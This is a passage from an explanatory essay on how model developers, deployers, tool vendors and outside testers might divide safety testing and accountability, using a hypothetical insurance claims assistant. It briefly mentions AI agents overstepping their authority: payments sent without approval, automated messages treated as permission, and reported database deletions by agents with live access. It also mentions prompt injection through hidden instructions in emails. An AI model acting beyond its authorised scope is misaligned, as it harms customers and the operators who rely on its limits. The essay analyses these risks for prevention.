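| Omission | An approved payment never goes out | Does the model sometimes stop before it finishes a long task? |
| Commission | A payment goes out without approval | Does the model treat automated messages as permission? |
| Too much | The customer gets £900 instead of £650 | Does the model check whether a figure includes deductions? |
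| Other than | £640 goes to the wrong customer | Does the model confuse similar records? |

The answers would be more useful to the insurer than an average safety score, because each suggests a test case. McDermid and colleagues also want developers to describe general causes of failure, such as distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in the model's training. They ask whether differences between French and German roads could lead a self-driving car to take an unsafe path. The insurer might ask whether a model trained mostly on American policies, which call an excess a "deductible", interprets British ones correctly.

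They describe this proposal as speculative. Engineers can define a deviation precisely in a conventional system because its purpose is narrow, but it is less clear what a general-purpose model is deviating from. The insurer can partly solve this problem because it knows what its assistant is for. Developers may also be able to build the list from failures they have already found in red teaming and field tests.

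McDermid and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence in a modular safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The model's developer could write one module on the general-purpose model. The insurer would write one on the model's use with retrieval and another on the whole assistant, including the payment limits. When the model changes, the insurer could see which parts of its argument depend on the developer's evidence.

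However, separate modules don't guarantee independent safeguards. If the insurer uses the same model to write replies and to check them, it may miss the same clause both times. Different models can also share weaknesses if their developers trained them on the same data. The developers are best placed to know about the shared data, and the insurer to know that it relies on both models.

### Who should run which tests?

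*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), divides testing into three layers according to what the tester studies and suggests who is best placed to evaluate each.

| Layer | Example from insurance | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the model misread exclusion clauses? | Model developer |
| Human interaction | Do customers drop valid claims after reading a reply? | Application developer, here the insurer |
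| Systemic impact | Do many insurers wrongly refuse the same kind of claim? | Governments, civic groups and other third parties |

Weidinger and colleagues expect most parties to have some responsibility at every layer, and application developers may have usage data that helps measure systemic impact. The framework is particularly useful for finding harms that a correct answer can cause, such as when a reply states a policy accurately but so confusingly that a customer gives up.

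Some faults don't fit neatly into any layer. If the payment tool times out and the assistant pays twice, the problem doesn't come purely from the model's capabilities or the customer's reaction. Weidinger and colleagues say that application developers are well placed to evaluate the technical parts they modify, such as filters. By the same reasoning, the insurer would be responsible for testing its tools and credentials.

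Xia and colleagues separate component evaluation from system evaluation. They map the necessary evaluations to stages of development and to the organisations in the supply chain, but leave an integrated framework to later work. They criticise developers' internal evaluations because these tend to exclude deployers, who might notice safety or performance problems that the developer would miss.

Their distinction between verification and validation also helps here. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. In the carpet claim, each part passed verification, but the whole assistant failed validation because it paid the wrong amount. A developer can verify many things about a model without knowing the insurer, but to validate the claims assistant it must know what the insurer and its customers expect.

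Both the supplier of an AI system and the company that deploys it may need to work on its guardrails. Xia and colleagues give the example of a driving system that detects when a driver's hands are off the wheel, then issues a warning in one region but slows the car in another. The supplier can test the detection, but the company deploying the system has to check that the response suits local conditions. Similarly, a supplier can test whether its filter recognises bank details, but the insurer has to decide which emails may contain them.

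### Rules for companies that modify models

Williams and colleagues ask which of these duties should become law. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's model through fine-tuning, scaffolding or other techniques. An insurer would count if it built a scaffold with tools, but not if it used the model unmodified.

They recommend voluntary guidance for upstream and downstream developers and, when governments regulate upstream developers, requiring those developers to consider how customers might modify a model. Regulators would also monitor downstream developers and add duties for some of them if necessary. Under one possible approach, these duties would apply only to a company that modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly alters the model's safeguards significantly or has other reasons to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable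 risk. The company would then have to register and show either that the risk remains acceptable or that it has added effective safeguards.

To show this, a company might only need to stay within the limits of the upstream developer's safety case, so it wouldn't have to repeat the developer's work on weapons and cyberattacks. The claims assistant would probably fall outside the duties altogether, which seems right for risks of that size. But these rules wouldn't settle who checks whether the assistant pays £640 to the right person.

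In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found few verified cases in which a downstream developer had caused concrete harm by modifying a model. The database deletions involving Replit and PocketOS came later. Both depended on the agents' access to live systems, so they strengthen the case for testing applications more than the case for making every deployer assess catastrophic risks.

### Newer schemes for sharing responsibility

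Several newer proposals focus on who should answer for a failure. *Delegation Rights* (2026) divides the main responsibilities among three parties. The agent's provider answers for missing logs and for actions outside the agent's authorised scope, the platform on which the agent acts answers for negligent authentication, and the account holder answers for fraudulent instructions. This division works well for an agent that pays a customer's bills through her bank, but it is less complete for the claims assistant because it gives no separate role to the company that trained the model.

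*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) uses a more flexible scheme, a RACI table that records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed in each scenario. For a wrongful payment, the insurer might be accountable, its claims team responsible for the investigation, the model developer consulted and the bank informed. The table makes gaps visible, but the companies still have to agree on what goes into it. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025) lists jobs that need an owner, including validation, approval of deployment, independent audit and incident response.

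*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a numerical method. It gives each party $p$ a score for each harmful event $\omega$ and each dimension of responsibility $d_k$:

$$R[p,\omega,d_k] \in [0,1]$$

Weights record how much each dimension matters. With good records of what each component did, an investigator could base the scores on what caused the failure. For the outdated policy wording, a trace could show that the search returned the 2023 document and that the model then read it correctly. The insurer would presumably get a high score and the model developer a low one. But people still have to choose the dimensions and weights, and a precise score could hide disagreement about them.

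### The case for more work upstream

The model's developer has the best access to it. It can inspect the weights, retrain the model and compare versions before release, while a deployer that uses an API may be unable to find the cause of a problem or fix it. Williams and colleagues point out that downstream developers may even weaken a model's safeguards without realising it.

A single fix by the model developer can also protect thousands of applications. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers can prevent a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than agent builders can by each adding their own safeguards. Developers are probably also better placed to block a common prompt-injection technique, although deployers would still need to limit the damage from attacks that get through.

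Deployers may also do too little testing because much of the benefit goes to others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes verification as a public good because each deployer pays for its own checks, while other companies benefit from the resulting tools and knowledge. Suppose a test of a popular email tool would cost the insurer £8,000, save it £5,000 in expected losses and save other users £20,000. The total savings exceed the cost, but the insurer would lose £3,000 if it paid for the test alone. The vendor could run the test instead, or the users could share the cost.

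Sharing would help small brokers most. If 200 brokers used the same configuration and shared one 100-hour assessment, each would pay for half an hour of it, but would still have to check its own permissions and client records.

### The case for more work downstream

A developer can't study every customer's application in depth. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service had more than 18,000 customer organisations by late 2023. Spending one day on each would have taken about 80 person-years, and many of the applications would have changed before the work was finished.

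Even a developer with unlimited staff would lack necessary information that the insurer has, such as which policy applies, which payments an adjuster has approved, who may see a claim and how much harm the insurer can tolerate. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety targets may allow at most one unsafe failure in a million operations, while attacks on AI models sometimes succeed tens of percent of the time. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the use. An attack that makes a joke-writing assistant produce a bad joke matters much less than one that makes the claims assistant send money.

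Williams and colleagues warn that giving upstream developers more responsibility could also lead them to forbid useful modifications or monitor customers more closely, perhaps by storing conversations for long periods. For the claims assistant, those conversations would include people's addresses, bank details and descriptions of what happened in their homes.

These arguments support both upstream and downstream testing, with different tests at each stage. The developer should look for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses that many customers will inherit. The insurer should test the complete assistant, because only the insurer can bring together the documents, permissions and correct payments. For problems that neither can test well alone, such as prompt injection, they should test different parts and share the results.

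### Can each side use the other as an excuse?

Even when work is clearly divided, everyone involved may still be able to blame someone else. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits four barriers to accountability in computing that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified. The first is "many hands", where several people contribute to a harm and it is hard to attribute responsibility to any of them. In the second, developers dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs", and in the third, companies blame the computer. The fourth is ownership without liability, where a company owns software but uses its terms of service to deny responsibility.

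All four could affect the claims assistant. Its developer might say that every model makes mistakes and point to the API terms, while the insurer blames the model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, which poor records worsen by making it difficult to find the failure or the party with the power to fix it.

Dividing software into modules may encourage this. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), companies may take responsibility only for the components they directly control and ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that each organisation in a chain can add its own prompts but see only those it added. If a vendor uses a hidden prompt to tell the model to be brief, the insurer may not understand why the assistant keeps leaving out the excess.

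Much of this research explains how accountability can fail without measuring how often it does. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* says that researchers have done relatively little to document the relationships between companies in these chains. But disputes over accountability do occur, as the argument between PocketOS and Railway over access tokens shows.

Application testing could also give developers an excuse to do less evaluation themselves. Goh and colleagues warn that their own framework may shift the burden of evaluation away from developers, and say that application tests should complement the developers' work.

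Overlapping checks can help, but only if neither party relaxes. Suppose the developer and the insurer each miss 20% of a certain kind of fault, independently. Together they miss 4%. If each relies on the other to be careful and starts to miss 50%, together they miss 25%, which is more than one careful party would miss alone. The parties should therefore agree on what each will test and show each other the results, rather than just state that both are "responsible for safety".

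Someone must also be responsible for faults that nobody listed. The deployer is the best default, because it decides to put the whole application into use and can switch it off. A developer that concealed a known weakness should still be responsible for it, as should a vendor whose tool does something its documentation rules out. The insurer also shouldn't blame a claims handler for approving a payment when a faulty search supplied the evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* criticises current rules for exposing the person who approves the last step but not the designer of the retrieval layer that caused the error.

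### A division for the claims assistant

The table gives one reasonable division of the work. A dagger (†) marks a contested entry.

| Risk | Model developer | Deployer | Tool vendor | Third-party tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Tests the model and builds safeguards | Keeps the safeguards on and reports attempts | No main role | Checks the developer's tests |
| Misread policy clauses | Tests how well the model reads contracts† | Tests it on its own policies | No main role | Maintains a shared insurance test |
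| Outdated policy wording | No main role | Tests the search and updates the index | Documents how the search handles versions | Samples answers for small deployers |
| Hidden instructions in emails | Attacks the model in several common scaffolds | Attacks the whole assistant and limits its access | Tests the filters and connections it sells | Runs the same attacks on competing models |
| Wrongful payments | Measures how often the model exceeds its authority | Sets limits and tests the whole assistant | Enforces limits where the money moves† | Checks high-risk applications before launch† |
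| Excessive permissions | No main role | Reviews permissions separately and together | Offers narrow credentials and explains them† | Tries to misuse the credentials |
| Parts that fail only in combination | Helps to reproduce the fault† | Tests the whole assistant | Defines each field its tool returns | Tests common combinations |
| Changes after an update | Gives notice and keeps the old version available† | Reruns its tests | Gives notice of changes to its tool | Compares versions |
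| The same error at many companies | Looks for patterns across customers† | Reports errors | Reports errors | Combines the reports |

The vendor's role is contested partly because vendors and their customers both control access. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places responsibility for allowing access with the tool's configuration, which handles the agent's request. But it also argues that users who accept a tool's terms become responsible for using it safely, except where there are serious bugs. For payments, it seems reasonable to expect the vendor to provide a working limit and the insurer to set it at the right amount.

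Cost explains several of the other daggers. A developer can't write tests for every industry or investigate every customer's fault, and a small broker may not be able to afford an outside tester. Keeping an old model available also costs money and may preserve a security weakness. Looking for patterns across customers could reveal a shared error early, but the developer might have to read private conversations.

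This division works only if information moves in both directions. EU law already requires some documentation to pass down, though not evaluation results, and few agent makers publish safety tests of their products. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers provide clear version information and suggest tests for modified models, while downstream developers report incidents and update the documentation to reflect their changes. For the claims assistant, the exchange could look like this:

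| Direction | Information | Is it contested? |
|---|---|---|
| Down to the insurer | Tested configurations, including instructions, tools and active filters | The principle isn't, but developers may want to keep some details confidential |
| Down to the insurer | Assumptions of use and suggested tests | Mostly over how many uses the developer should cover |
| Down to the insurer | Known failures and the conditions that cause them | Yes, because details can help attackers or competitors |
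| Down to the insurer | Notices of changes to models, filters and tools | Yes, over how much notice to give, especially for urgent security fixes |
| Up to the developer or vendor | Incidents, with the relevant parts of the trace | Yes, because traces contain personal data and may expose the insurer to claims |
| Up to the developer or vendor | Failed tests and the exact configuration | Mostly over who pays to reproduce and investigate them |

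The insurer can avoid some of these problems by reproducing an incident with an invented customer before reporting it. If the assistant still pays £900 instead of £650, the developer can investigate without seeing anyone's real claim. If a security fix is urgent, the developer could change the model first and tell the insurer the same day, so the insurer can suspend payments until it has rerun its tests.
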